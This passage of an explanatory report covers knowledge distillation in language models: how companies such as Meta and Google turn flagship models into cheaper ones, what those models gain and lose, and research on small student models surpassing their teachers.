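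The several-fold saving that Epoch AI estimates is much smaller than the saving in the worked example, where a follower pays under 1% of the cost, because the two figures have different baselines. The 1% compares the follower's bill with the combined bill for student and teacher. Epoch AI compares the follower with a developer trying to reach the same level without a teacher, and the follower still has to pretrain a good base model. The halving that Busbridge and colleagues found for their 10-billion-parameter student comes from a similar comparison, although they measured loss on ordinary text and Epoch AI looked mostly at exam scores.

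Leading companies distil their own models too, so the saving narrows the gap between them and their followers only to the extent that followers gain more from it. If both gained equally, a tenfold gap would remain tenfold. Epoch AI thinks followers gain more, because they can learn from models whose development they did not pay for.

Epoch AI lists several limits on the advantage of learning from a stronger model. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad range of skills. Distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and do worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. Leading companies could also keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers.

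Reinforcement learning also limits the savings from a teacher. Interconnects notes that most of the computing in this stage goes to generating the student's own attempts, so a lab learning from a teacher still needs its own chips and training environments. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI, and reducing the computing for a final run doesn't reduce the larger amount used for experiments.

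## How AI companies turn their flagship models into cheaper products

Most large AI companies sell a flagship model alongside smaller, faster, cheaper ones. Because a company owns its flagship, it can use any method of distillation to make the smaller models. Some companies have described their methods in detail, while others have said only that one model is "based on" another, which may or may not mean distillation.

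### From a large teacher to a product

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced three mixture-of-experts models and credited the quality of the two smaller ones, Maverick and Scout, to distillation from the largest, Behemoth. Behemoth uses 288 billion of its nearly 2 trillion parameters for each token. Maverick uses 17 billion of 400 billion and runs on a single server. Scout uses 17 billion of 109 billion and fits on one H100 chip if its parameters are stored at low precision. Meta released Maverick and Scout while it was still training Behemoth, and described the distillation in detail only for Maverick.

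To reduce computation, Meta had Maverick learn from Behemoth during pretraining, a method it calls codistillation. By the rule that training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading it, running Behemoth over Maverick's training text would take 5.6 times as many operations as training Maverick on that text. But Behemoth already computes probabilities for every token of its own training text, and a student trained on the same text can reuse them with little extra computation. Meta did this for most of Maverick's training text and ran Behemoth separately only on text it had added for Maverick.

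Meta trained Maverick on both the teacher's probabilities and the actual next tokens, and changed the balance between them during training. Meta gave no reason, but the probabilities of a teacher that is still in training are uninformative at first, so they are presumably more useful later in the run.

The rest of Maverick's training depended less on the teacher. Meta used Llama models to judge which fine-tuning examples were easy and discarded more than half of the data. For Behemoth it discarded 95%. It did this because it had found that too much fine-tuning made a model less likely to try different approaches during reinforcement learning, which lowered its accuracy in reasoning, coding and maths. NVIDIA gave a similar reason for moving data from fine-tuning to midtraining. Meta then ran reinforcement learning on hard prompts, repeatedly using the partly trained model to filter out prompts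 that had become easy.

Google had used soft labels in pretraining a year earlier. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes three open-weight models. Google trained the largest, with 27 billion parameters, from scratch, but trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models to match a larger model's probabilities instead of predicting the next token. Developers often use distillation to shorten a small model's training, but Google trained these two on more than 50 times the amount of text that makes the best use of a computing budget. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is over 2 trillion tokens for the smallest model. Such long training makes sense for a model that many people will run, because the company pays for training once and the extra training doesn't raise the cost of each answer. Google described the resulting models as competitive with models two to three times their size.

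Other companies use the teacher later in training, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did with their smaller models. For its Minitron models, NVIDIA removed parts of a larger model and then distilled the original into what was left.

### What "based on" means

| Small model | How its developer describes it | Does this mean distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Trained on a larger model's probabilities | Yes |
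| Llama 4 Maverick | Codistilled from Behemoth | Yes |
| DeepSeek's small R1 models | Fine-tuned on R1's outputs | Yes |
| Smaller Qwen3 models | Trained on teacher text, then on-policy | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite | "Based on" Gemini 3 Pro | Not necessarily |
| Gemma 4 | Same research and technology as Gemini 3 | Not necessarily |
| Gemini Nano 4, for phones | Based on Gemma 4 | Not necessarily |

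Google's descriptions of its Gemini models are the hardest to interpret. Flash is its cheaper line, Flash-Lite is cheaper still, and Pro was the flagship until Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Flash as built on the "reasoning foundation" of 3 Pro, refers readers to 3 Pro's card for the design and training data, and never mentions distillation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* card uses the same wording about 3 Pro. Google also uses "based on" to relate a new Flash model to the Flash model it replaced, so the phrase could mean distillation, further training of the same parameters, or just a shared design and shared data.

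The same is true of Google's open and phone models. Google wrote in its launch post for *Gemma 4* that it had built the models from the same "research and technology" as Gemini 3. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), Google based the fast version of its phone model on the smallest Gemma 4 model and the fuller version on the next size up.

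When a company doesn't say how it made a smaller model, outsiders often call the model "distilled". *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of how well models recall facts, applies the label to the smaller Gemini models and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and nano. Epoch AI also treats OpenAI's mini models as distilled. These descriptions may well be right, since Anthropic has said that frontier labs routinely distil their own models, but that general statement doesn't confirm how any particular product was made.

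*The Future of Facts* also lists the date at which each model's training data ends, which is January 2025 for all three sizes of Gemini and August 2025 for all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Matching dates would be expected if a company trains its tiers on much the same data, with or without distillation. The paper also notes that Google reportedly stores Flash-Lite's parameters as 4-bit numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run but can make it somewhat less accurate. So distillation isn't the only possible reason a cheap model does worse than its flagship.

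### What the cheaper models keep and lose

The table compares larger and smaller models from the same company. The first two sets of scores come from Google, and the votes come from Epoch AI.

| Larger and smaller model | Measure | Larger | Smaller | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 50 | 51 | $20, $7.50 |
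| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite | OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 83.0 | 74.0 | $7.50, $2.50 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite | GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 1421 | 1140 | $7.50, $2.50 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | Human voters' preference | 56% | 44% | |

In the GPT-5 comparison, the small model looks almost as good as the large one. Voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, and 50% would mean the two were equally good. Epoch AI thinks this slightly overstates the small model's quality, because mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks and often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of facts. People who vote on chat answers mostly ask questions that either model can handle, and they may not notice a wrong fact. Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers had the same trouble judging models that imitated ChatGPT.

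Google reported a larger loss for Flash-Lite. In its *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* (July 2026), Flash-Lite scored 281 points below 3.6 Flash on professional tasks, about four times the gap between 3.6 Flash and its predecessor. But Flash-Lite also beat the larger Gemini 3 Flash, released seven months earlier, by 54.2% to 49.6% on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro and by 74.0% to 65.1% on OSWorld-Verified. Customers who buy the small model may therefore get roughly what the middle one offered less than a year before.

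The losses are easier to measure when researchers have the weights of both models. In *Solving Without Stopping*, students with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters solved 92%, 74% and 55% as many maths problems as their 8-billion-parameter teacher on a single attempt when they answered directly. With long reasoning, they solved 76%, 46% and 34% as many. The loss was largest on hard problems. On the 2026 AIME, the two smaller students with long reasoning reached at most a tenth of the teacher's success rate, while on school word problems every student could solve nearly as many as the teacher when given many attempts. An average score can therefore hide a large loss on the work people buy a flagship to do.

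The difference in cost can also be larger than the difference in price per token, because the models write different amounts of text. On the day Google released Hydrogen, the programmer Simon Willison asked three Gemini 4 models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle (Willison, 2026, *llm-gemini 0.37*). At the highest setting he tried, Carbon, one of the two flagships, wrote 20,305 tokens in just over four minutes, while Hydrogen wrote 5,311 in 19 seconds. Google doubled Carbon's and Argon's prices on 1 December (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). At the new prices, Carbon's drawing would cost about 41 cents and Hydrogen's 4 cents, a tenfold difference, although Carbon's price per token is only 2.7 times as high. Hydrogen's drawing was also much plainer. Willison got only one drawing per setting, so the comparison is more an illustration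 than a test.

The prices of small models vary widely between companies. Google charges $7.50 per million output tokens for Hydrogen, while Willison lists Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at $0.50 each. Google's cheaper models have also become more expensive. Gemini 3 Flash cost $3 per million output tokens in December 2025, compared with about $12 for 3 Pro, according to the software company Tessl (2025).

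### When the cheaper model wins

A company's cheaper model sometimes beats its flagship. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78% on SWE-bench Verified, and Google's *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* reports that it outperformed 3 Pro at agentic coding, meaning programming tasks that a model carries out with tools. 9to5Google (2025) reported that Flash also beat 3 Pro on MMMU Pro, a set of questions about images, and on two tests of tool use.

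Google's model card for 3 Flash doesn't explain the coding result, and describes the model as "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro". A model can be better at one kind of task and still be worse overall. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that another Flash model, 3.5 Flash, ranked first in maths but 31st in coding on Text Arena, where users vote between models' answers. Google released 3 Flash a month after 3 Pro, so it may also have benefited from another month of research.

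Google says its lower-cost model Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, against 50 for Argon (Riley, 2026, *Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lower-cost model said to outscore Argon*). A new, higher thinking level raised Hydrogen's score to 54. A one-point difference means little, and Google doesn't present Hydrogen as a replacement for Argon. It recommends Argon and Carbon for designing systems and finding subtle bugs, and Hydrogen for writing code and running tests. Google's coding tool can also pick between Hydrogen and Carbon during a session. In Google's tests, this feature came close to Carbon's success rate while using 24% less of the customer's quota.

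A smaller model's lead in some skills matters for safety testing. Google DeepMind did not rely on separate tests of 3 Flash for the most dangerous abilities it monitors. It reasoned that 3 Flash was unlikely to reach any of its danger thresholds because 3 Pro, which was more capable, had not. This is reasonable if the smaller model is weaker in every relevant way, but less convincing for skills in which the smaller model is ahead. Google also gave vetted cybersecurity defenders access to Argon nearly two weeks before other developers, but skipped that step for Hydrogen.

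### Spreading the cost of the flagship

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation saves computing only if the developer doesn't train the teacher for one student alone. A company that sells its flagship meets that condition, since customers pay to use the teacher itself. It can also use one flagship for many products. By Google's descriptions, at least seven cheaper models trace back to Gemini 3 Pro. These are 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, the four Flash models that followed 3 Flash, and a version of 3.5 Flash that Google trained to find security flaws. Google can also spread the cost of the research behind the flagship across these models, and Epoch AI gives research costs as the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable.

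The biggest saving comes from running the smaller model. Google said its model APIs processed about 22 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter of 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). That is almost 32 trillion tokens a day, about as much text as Meta used to train Llama 4.

Google doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but Meta's give an idea of the scale. Processing 32 trillion tokens a day would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations with a model like Behemoth and about 1.1 × 10²⁴ with one like Maverick. Training both models on 30 trillion tokens would take about 5.5 × 10²⁵. In just over three days, a company that moved all its traffic from the large model to the small one would save as much computing as both training runs used. This overstates the saving, because a lot of traffic is cached input that takes little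 computing, and few customers would send everything to the flagship. But even if nine tenths of the tokens took no computing, the saving would equal the computing used for both training runs in about a month.

With traffic like this, a company can justify spending a lot to make a small model slightly better. Small models are also easier to experiment on. Shao reported that, according to people cited by the Wall Street Journal, Google's Flash models need less computing to modify than its Pro models, so several research teams can test different ideas at once. Google said its supply of computing was still limited.

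The economics look worse if the company never sells the teacher, because revenue from the smaller models then has to cover the teacher's whole training cost. Training Behemoth, the teacher, takes about 17 times as many operations as training Maverick on the same text.

### When the flagship is late or cancelled

Meta never released Behemoth. *llama 4*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's personal website, attributes this to poor performance, and Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta had discussed abandoning it for a closed model. Maverick and Scout were already on sale or free to download by then, so the cancellation of their teacher did not affect them.

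But releasing the students early meant that Maverick learned from a teacher Meta hadn't finished training, and under Busbridge and colleagues' equation, a student's loss depends on its teacher's loss. If Behemoth was as disappointing as Lockwood believes, Maverick may have inherited some of its weaknesses. Lockwood considers the whole Llama 4 family a failure, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of that was due to the teacher.

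Google's experience in 2026 is a better test of whether a company's small models can improve without a new flagship. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. In July the company was still testing it with partners, and *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) attributed the delay partly to the model's coding ability. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google discarded some candidates because they didn't improve enough on Flash. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists no 3.5 Pro release between 3.1 Pro in February and Gemini 4 Argon in October.

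Google released four Flash models in less than four months. The model cards for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) each list the previous Flash model as the basis, starting with 3 Flash for 3.5 Flash. Between May and July, Flash's score rose from 37% to 49% on the coding test DeepSWE and from 49.7% to 63.9% on MLE Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks.

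Google also gave its small models newer knowledge without releasing a new Pro model. According to 9to5Google, the training data of 3.6 Flash ends in March 2026, while that of earlier versions ended in January 2025. The model card for 3.6 Flash names only 3.5 Flash as its basis and doesn't identify the source of the extra 14 months of data. It could have been new text, an unreleased teacher model, or both. Google was testing versions of 3.5 Pro that summer, and a model that isn't good enough to sell can still write training examples. The Flash releases therefore don't prove that the small models improved without a stronger one.

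They also didn't keep Google at the frontier. In early September, 3.8 Flash was Google's best model on the Artificial Analysis index but ranked tenth overall. By then, Google had begun pretraining Gemini 4, which it called its most ambitious run so far. In November, Hydrogen scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 18.2% for 3.8 Flash.

The new flagships may not explain that jump. Flash-Lite had already risen from 31% to 54% on an older version of the same test between March and July, when Google released no new Pro model. Hydrogen came out a week after the newest entry in the list of model cards, so the list doesn't show which model it is based on. It may have learned from Argon or Carbon, or it may only have had the same new data and training methods.

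## How a student can surpass its teacher

A student that copies its teacher perfectly can't be better than it. The soft-label loss is lowest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does. A student at that minimum makes each choice, including the wrong ones, as often as its teacher does.

In the earlier three-token example, the teacher's probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the lowest possible loss was 0.802. Suppose only the first token is correct, and a student gives it a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05. This student is right more often than its teacher, but its loss is 0.972, which is worse than the 0.887 of the student that chose the correct token only half the time. Further imitation would make the better student less accurate.

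The argument applies only to a student that copies its teacher exactly and learns from nothing else. Most small students end up well below their teachers, as all of those in *Solving Without Stopping* did. But a student can surpass its teacher if training ends before the copy is exact, if the developer gives it better material than the teacher's raw output, or if it also learns from a signal that doesn't come from the teacher, such as whether its answers are correct.

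### Larger students and random errors

The oldest results come from students at least as large as their teachers. *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 2018 paper on "born-again" networks, whose students outperformed teachers of the same size. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI described weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers outperforms the weaker model.

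One likely reason a student can surpass its teacher is that some of the teacher's errors are random. If a teacher mislabels 20% of its examples at random, the student can reproduce those errors only by memorising each one, but it can learn the rule behind the other 80%. If the teacher instead makes the same mistake whenever a negative number appears, the student will learn that mistake too, because it follows a rule.

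Busbridge and colleagues found that a larger student's lead over its teacher disappears with enough distillation text. They distilled teachers of up to 2.7 billion parameters into larger students, some of which predicted text better than their teachers did. As the researchers increased the distillation text from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens, the student's loss fell below the teacher's, then rose back to the teacher's level. A larger student can represent everything the teacher does, so with enough examples it eventually matches the teacher. The researchers don't explain why the student is temporarily better, but one plausible explanation is that it learns the teacher's general rules before the teacher's random errors.

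This helps only a developer that can train a student larger than its teacher. A company making a cheaper version of its flagship model deliberately trains a smaller student.

### Checking the teacher's answers

A developer can also remove the teacher's mistakes from the training text. If a teacher solves each problem in a set in 30% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts at a problem is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. By discarding the wrong attempts, the developer can give the student correct solutions to about 94% of those problems. The student's ceiling is then the share of problems the teacher solves at least once in many attempts, rather than the teacher's success rate on a single attempt.

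Filtering takes more attempts as problems get harder. If the teacher succeeds in 2% of attempts, eight attempts have only a 15% chance of producing at least one correct solution, and the developer needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance.

Checking only the final answer can also let bad reasoning through. A teacher that guesses on four-option questions has a 90% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right, even though the reasoning in that attempt is worthless. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) left multiple-choice and true-or-false questions out of their maths data.

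Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA used this kind of check to choose problems for reinforcement learning, rather than to collect text for the student to copy. They gave DeepSeek-R1 up to eight attempts at each maths question and kept the question if R1's most common answer was correct. Many of the questions R1 never solved turned out to be ambiguous or garbled by scanning software. They also dropped questions that R1 answered in fewer than 2,000 tokens, which left about 49,000 questions. For programming, they excluded every problem that R1 failed eight times. This probably removed many broken questions, but it also removed any sound ones that were too hard for R1. A student would most clearly surpass R1 by solving those.

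Filtering matters less in on-policy distillation, where Yang and colleagues found that a teacher could help about as much on problems it got wrong as on those it solved.

### Stopping before the copy is complete

A student can have a higher average than its teacher without being better at everything. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) separates the questions on which the student does at least as well as its teacher from those on which the teacher does better. The student has the higher average if its lead on the first group outweighs its shortfall on the second. More training examples can reduce the shortfall, but only as far as the student's size allows. Ordinary distillation reduces both the shortfall and the lead.

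Zhong and colleagues compared a student with its teacher in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The student was a small version of Google's Gemma 4, and the teacher was the 31-billion-parameter version. Before training, the student succeeded in 16.5% of tasks and the teacher in 68.9%. During on-policy distillation, the student rose to 82.8%, almost 14 points above its teacher, then fell to 73.7% by the end of training. They call this distillation overshoot. The same rise and fall appeared in nine of the 11 runs they compared, which used several versions of on-policy distillation.

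One explanation for how a student can surpass its teacher is that distillation repairs the student's bad decisions faster than it erodes good decisions the teacher wouldn't have made. In one task, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen student had to heat an apple. By the 15th update, the probability it gave to going to the microwave had risen from 0.00009 to 0.87. Over the same period, the probability it gave to the correct next command, "heat apple", fell from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher gave that command only 0.076. The repair was much larger than the erosion, so the student started to succeed.

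At their peaks, the Gemma and Qwen students each solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed and more than 93% of those that their teachers usually solved. After the Qwen student's peak, the average probability it gave to successful actions that its teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates. Forward KL lowers the score of any token to which the student gives more probability than the teacher does, whether or not the task succeeded.

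#### The two-decision model

Zhong and colleagues use a simple model to show how a student can pass its teacher while the imitation loss falls steadily. A task requires two correct decisions. The student makes them correctly with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, so it succeeds with probability $p_1p_2$. The teacher's probabilities are $q_1$ and $q_2$. During training, each of the student's probabilities moves towards the teacher's:

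$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = k_i\,p_i(1-p_i)(q_i-p_i)$$

The constant $k_i$ sets how quickly the student's probability for decision $i$ changes. In the researchers' example, the teacher makes each of the two decisions correctly 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 68.9% of tasks. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it succeeds in 9.9%. The constant is 40 times as large for the student's weak decision ($k_2 = 1$) as for its strong one ($k_1 = 0.025$). Solving the equation gives the following course, with time in arbitrary units.

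| Time | Strong decision | Weak decision | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 99% | 50% | 49% |
| 16 | 99% | 80% | 79% |
| 50 | 99% | 83% | 82% |
| 460 | 95% | 83% | 79% |
| 770 | 90% | 83% | 75% |
| 1,220 | 85% | 83% | 71% |
| Limit | 83% | 83% | 69% |

The student surpasses its teacher because it picks up the teacher's strength before it loses its own. A developer who tracked only the imitation loss would see steady progress, even while the success rate fell from 82% to 69%. In this model, a student that starts no better than the teacher at either decision never gets ahead, because it has no strength of its own to combine with the teacher's.

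The researchers chose the two speeds to illustrate the effect and didn't fit them to data. With these speeds the student keeps most of its lead for a long time, whereas the real students lost useful actions within a few updates. Real tasks also involve many decisions that affect each other.

#### Keeping the successful choices

It is hard to stop training at the student's peak because a developer doesn't know in advance when it will come, and performance peaks at different times on different kinds of task. The Gemma student did best at finding and examining objects after 15 updates, and at heating and cooling tasks after 30. Stopping the Qwen run at the first dip in its training success gave 79.8%, slightly below its teacher's 80.0%.

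Zhong and colleagues' solution, called SPOD, keeps the student's successful choices and lets the teacher correct the others. If the student completes a task and gave one of its actions a higher probability than the teacher did, SPOD drops the teacher's signal for that action. It also pushes the student's probability for the action up whenever that probability is below 0.5. This push would work less well if the teacher's signal stayed. In a simplified case where the teacher gives the action a probability of 0.16, the student's probability would settle at 0.4.

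The table shows success rates for the two students on ALFWorld and two other simulations, one of online shopping and one of science experiments.

| Student and test | Student before | Teacher | Ordinary distillation, peak | Ordinary distillation, end | SPOD, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, ALFWorld | 11.6 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen 2B, WebShop | 7.9 | 34.1 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
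| Qwen 2B, ScienceWorld | 6.1 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 55.9 |
| Gemma E4B, ALFWorld | 16.5 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemma E4B, WebShop | 27.3 | 38.0 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 48.1 |
| Gemma E4B, ScienceWorld | 22.6 | 61.1 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.7 |

With SPOD, every student finished above its teacher, by up to 20 points. The smallest lead, 0.6 points for Gemma on ScienceWorld, is about one task out of 180 and could easily be noise. Unlike ordinary distillation, SPOD also uses a record of whether each task succeeded, so part of its advantage comes from the same source as reinforcement learning's. Without this information, the ordinary runs still beat their teachers at the peak in five of the six cases, although the researchers found those peaks by looking at the test results.

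There is similar evidence from maths that a teacher's preferences can hurt. Sabbaghi and colleagues took 512 of a student's answers and found the point in each where teacher and student disagreed most. They replaced the student's token with the teacher's top choice and had the student continue from that point. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%.

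### Going further in the teacher's direction

When a teacher is an improved version of the student, a comparison of the two shows the direction of the improvement. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, trained students to go further in that direction than the teacher had. If $q$ is the teacher's probability and $r$ is that of a reference model, usually the student before distillation, the student's target is

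$$\ln p = \ln q + (s-1)(\ln q - \ln r)$$

plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $s = 1$ the target is the teacher itself. Above 1, the student exaggerates whatever the teacher changed.

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the probability of a useful token from 20% to 40% and lowered that of the only alternative from 80% to 60%. With $s = 1.25$, the student's target for the useful token is 46%, and with $s = 1.5$ it is 52%. The method helps only if more of the same change is an improvement, which is not always true. In the experiments, $s = 1.25$ worked better than ordinary distillation, but $s = 1.5$ could make training unstable and lower the scores. The researchers suggest that at high values of $s$ the student learns to produce tokens that the teacher favours by accident.

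Their student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its teachers were copies with extra reinforcement learning in maths or programming.

| Model | Four maths competitions | Three programming tests |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, extrapolated | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| One student taught by both teachers, extrapolated | 47.7 | 62.0 |

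The extrapolated student beat its maths teacher by two points and its programming teacher by one. To check whether the maths teacher had not trained for long enough, the researchers gave it another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Its score rose only to 46.9, while the student had reached 48.0 after 50 steps of distillation. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) reports similar leads for students whose teachers came from the same model, such as one that scored 36.2 in maths against its teacher's 35.3. In one of the four model families tested, the student only matched its teacher in maths and was slightly behind in programming.

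Extrapolation improved a small student but didn't take it past a much larger teacher. The teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged 59.7 on the four maths competitions, while its 4-billion-parameter student averaged 42.6 with ordinary distillation and 45.3 with extrapolation. The method works better when the reference model is the version of the teacher from before reinforcement learning. A company has that version of its own flagship, but a closed provider's customers can't use the method at all.

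### Reinforcement learning as a second stage

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not limit the student to the teacher's ability, because a correct answer earns a reward whether or not the teacher would have found it. Developers often run it after distillation, when the student already succeeds often enough to learn from the rewards.

The student models DeepSeek released in January 2025 are a good test of whether a student can surpass its teacher, because DeepSeek trained them on R1's text without any reinforcement learning. Later that year, the Chinese developer Skywork (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, 2025) and Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA each added reinforcement learning. The NVIDIA results in the table come from doing this training on maths problems alone.

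| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671B) | 79.8 | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| 32B student | 72.9 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
| 32B student after Skywork's reinforcement learning | 82.2 | 73.3 | 63.0 |
| 14B student | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| 14B student after NVIDIA's reinforcement learning | 78.6 | 67.4 | 58.9 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| 7B student after NVIDIA's reinforcement learning | 69.0 | 53.6 | 44.4 |

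Skywork's 32-billion-parameter model outscored R1 on both maths exams but not in programming. NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter model nearly matched R1 in maths. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on maths improved programming, while another 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on maths solutions scored just 19.3 on LiveCodeBench. They report that reinforcement learning increased the share of problems their models could solve at least once in up to 1,024 attempts, whereas in the Qwen3 comparison it raised only single-attempt scores.

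Reinforcement learning produces large gains, but Skywork leads R1 by only 2.4 and 3.3 points, which is one problem or less on a 30-problem exam. Scores also vary widely between single runs. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student repeatedly, and the student's scores ranged from 60% to 80% on the 2024 exam and from 43% to 70% on the 2025 one. The student had no reinforcement learning, yet its best run on the 2024 exam matched R1's 79.8%. Averaging many runs removes most of this variation.

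Reinforcement learning after distillation doesn't always work. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no meaningful gains from the reinforcement-learning runs it examined on models distilled from R1, although similar methods clearly improved base models. Skywork and NVIDIA published better results a month later. The scale and details of the training may explain the difference, since NVIDIA used 128 H100 chips.

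The quality of the distilled model still matters after reinforcement learning. In a follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), NVIDIA ran the same reinforcement learning on several distilled 7-billion-parameter models. The gap between two of its own models narrowed, but DeepSeek's student remained substantially behind the better of them. Reinforcement learning can take a student past its teacher in some subjects without making up for a much weaker start.

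#### When to drop the teacher

A developer can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning, but the two eventually conflict. In *RetireOPD*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld with a teacher of the same size. The teacher worked from written notes on useful skills for each task and had practised using them, while the student had no notes. At first the teacher's signal and the rewards pushed the student in the same direction. Once the student had learned the skills, the rewards began to favour actions that the teacher wouldn't have taken, and the teacher's signal held the student back.

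The RetireOPD method drops the teacher once the gap between the student's and the teacher's probabilities has stopped shrinking and the student's success rate has reached 90% of the teacher's. Training then continues with reinforcement learning alone.

| Training of the 3B student | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Distillation alone | 74.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 75.0 |
| Teacher's own score | 79.7 |
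| Both throughout | 82.8 |
| Both, then reinforcement learning alone after step 60 | 93.8 |

Dropping the teacher seems to matter more than exactly when it happens. With other settings, RetireOPD dropped the teacher between steps 50 and 100, and the student still reached 89% to 91%. Zhong and colleagues tested a similar rule and got a worse result than with SPOD, but they stopped training when the student reached its teacher's level, so the student never got the later practice that RetireOPD relies on.

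Sabbaghi and colleagues give a theoretical reason why adding rewards to imitation may not be enough. They prove that for any weight the developer gives to imitation, there is some task on which a small training step makes the student worse, even though the teacher is better than the student. In theory, their own method of weighting the teacher's preferences avoids this problem and lets a student that starts as an exact copy of its teacher improve.

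### How strong the beaten teachers were

Students had the largest leads over teachers that weren't particularly good at the task. For the three simulations, Zhong and colleagues used off-the-shelf teachers without training them further. The small Qwen student scored 85.2, 42.8 and 52.8 when trained with reinforcement learning alone, while the 27-billion-parameter teacher scored 80.0, 34.1 and 42.4. Since the student could surpass the teacher without learning from it, its lead after learning from the teacher needs no special explanation. SPOD was still worth using, since it scored 5.5 points higher on average than reinforcement learning alone and took about a quarter of the GPU time.

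Yu and colleagues' results are similar. They compared their method, RetireOPD, mainly with a standard form of reinforcement learning, but they also report results for a newer form, GiGPO. Without a teacher, GiGPO brought the 3-billion-parameter model to 92.2% on ALFWorld, close to RetireOPD's 93.8% and well above the teacher's 79.7%. The teacher seems to have helped more on WebShop, where RetireOPD reached 77.3% and GiGPO reached 69.5%. Size alone didn't make a model a good teacher, since an off-the-shelf 7-billion-parameter model brought the 3-billion-parameter student to only 38.3% on ALFWorld.

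All of these tasks have answers that software can check, and most are narrow. Household simulations, for example, have a short list of possible actions, so a small model can master them. Success on these tasks is weak evidence that a student could surpass its teacher in writing, scientific knowledge or long software projects, where answers are harder to check and the teacher's size and training data matter more.

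Of the teachers these students surpassed, R1 was the closest to a frontier model. DeepSeek had presented it as equal to OpenAI's o1 only four months before Skywork published its results, and Skywork's student had about a twentieth of R1's parameters. But the student beat R1 only in competition maths, and only by about one problem per exam. R1 also received no further training while Skywork's student did. The owner of a frontier model can give it more reinforcement learning too, and usually has more chips to do so. NVIDIA's runs spent about 80% of their time generating the model's own attempts, so reinforcement learning on this scale is hard for a follower with few chips. Such a follower could train without a teacher, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, but a good distilled model is a better starting point.

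## How much frontier outputs contribute to follower models

Anthropic attributes about 190 million exchanges with its Claude models between March and July 2026 to five Chinese developers. There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese developers have collected American models' outputs on a large scale. There is much less evidence about how much this improved their models, and experienced model builders disagree.

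### What the American companies allege

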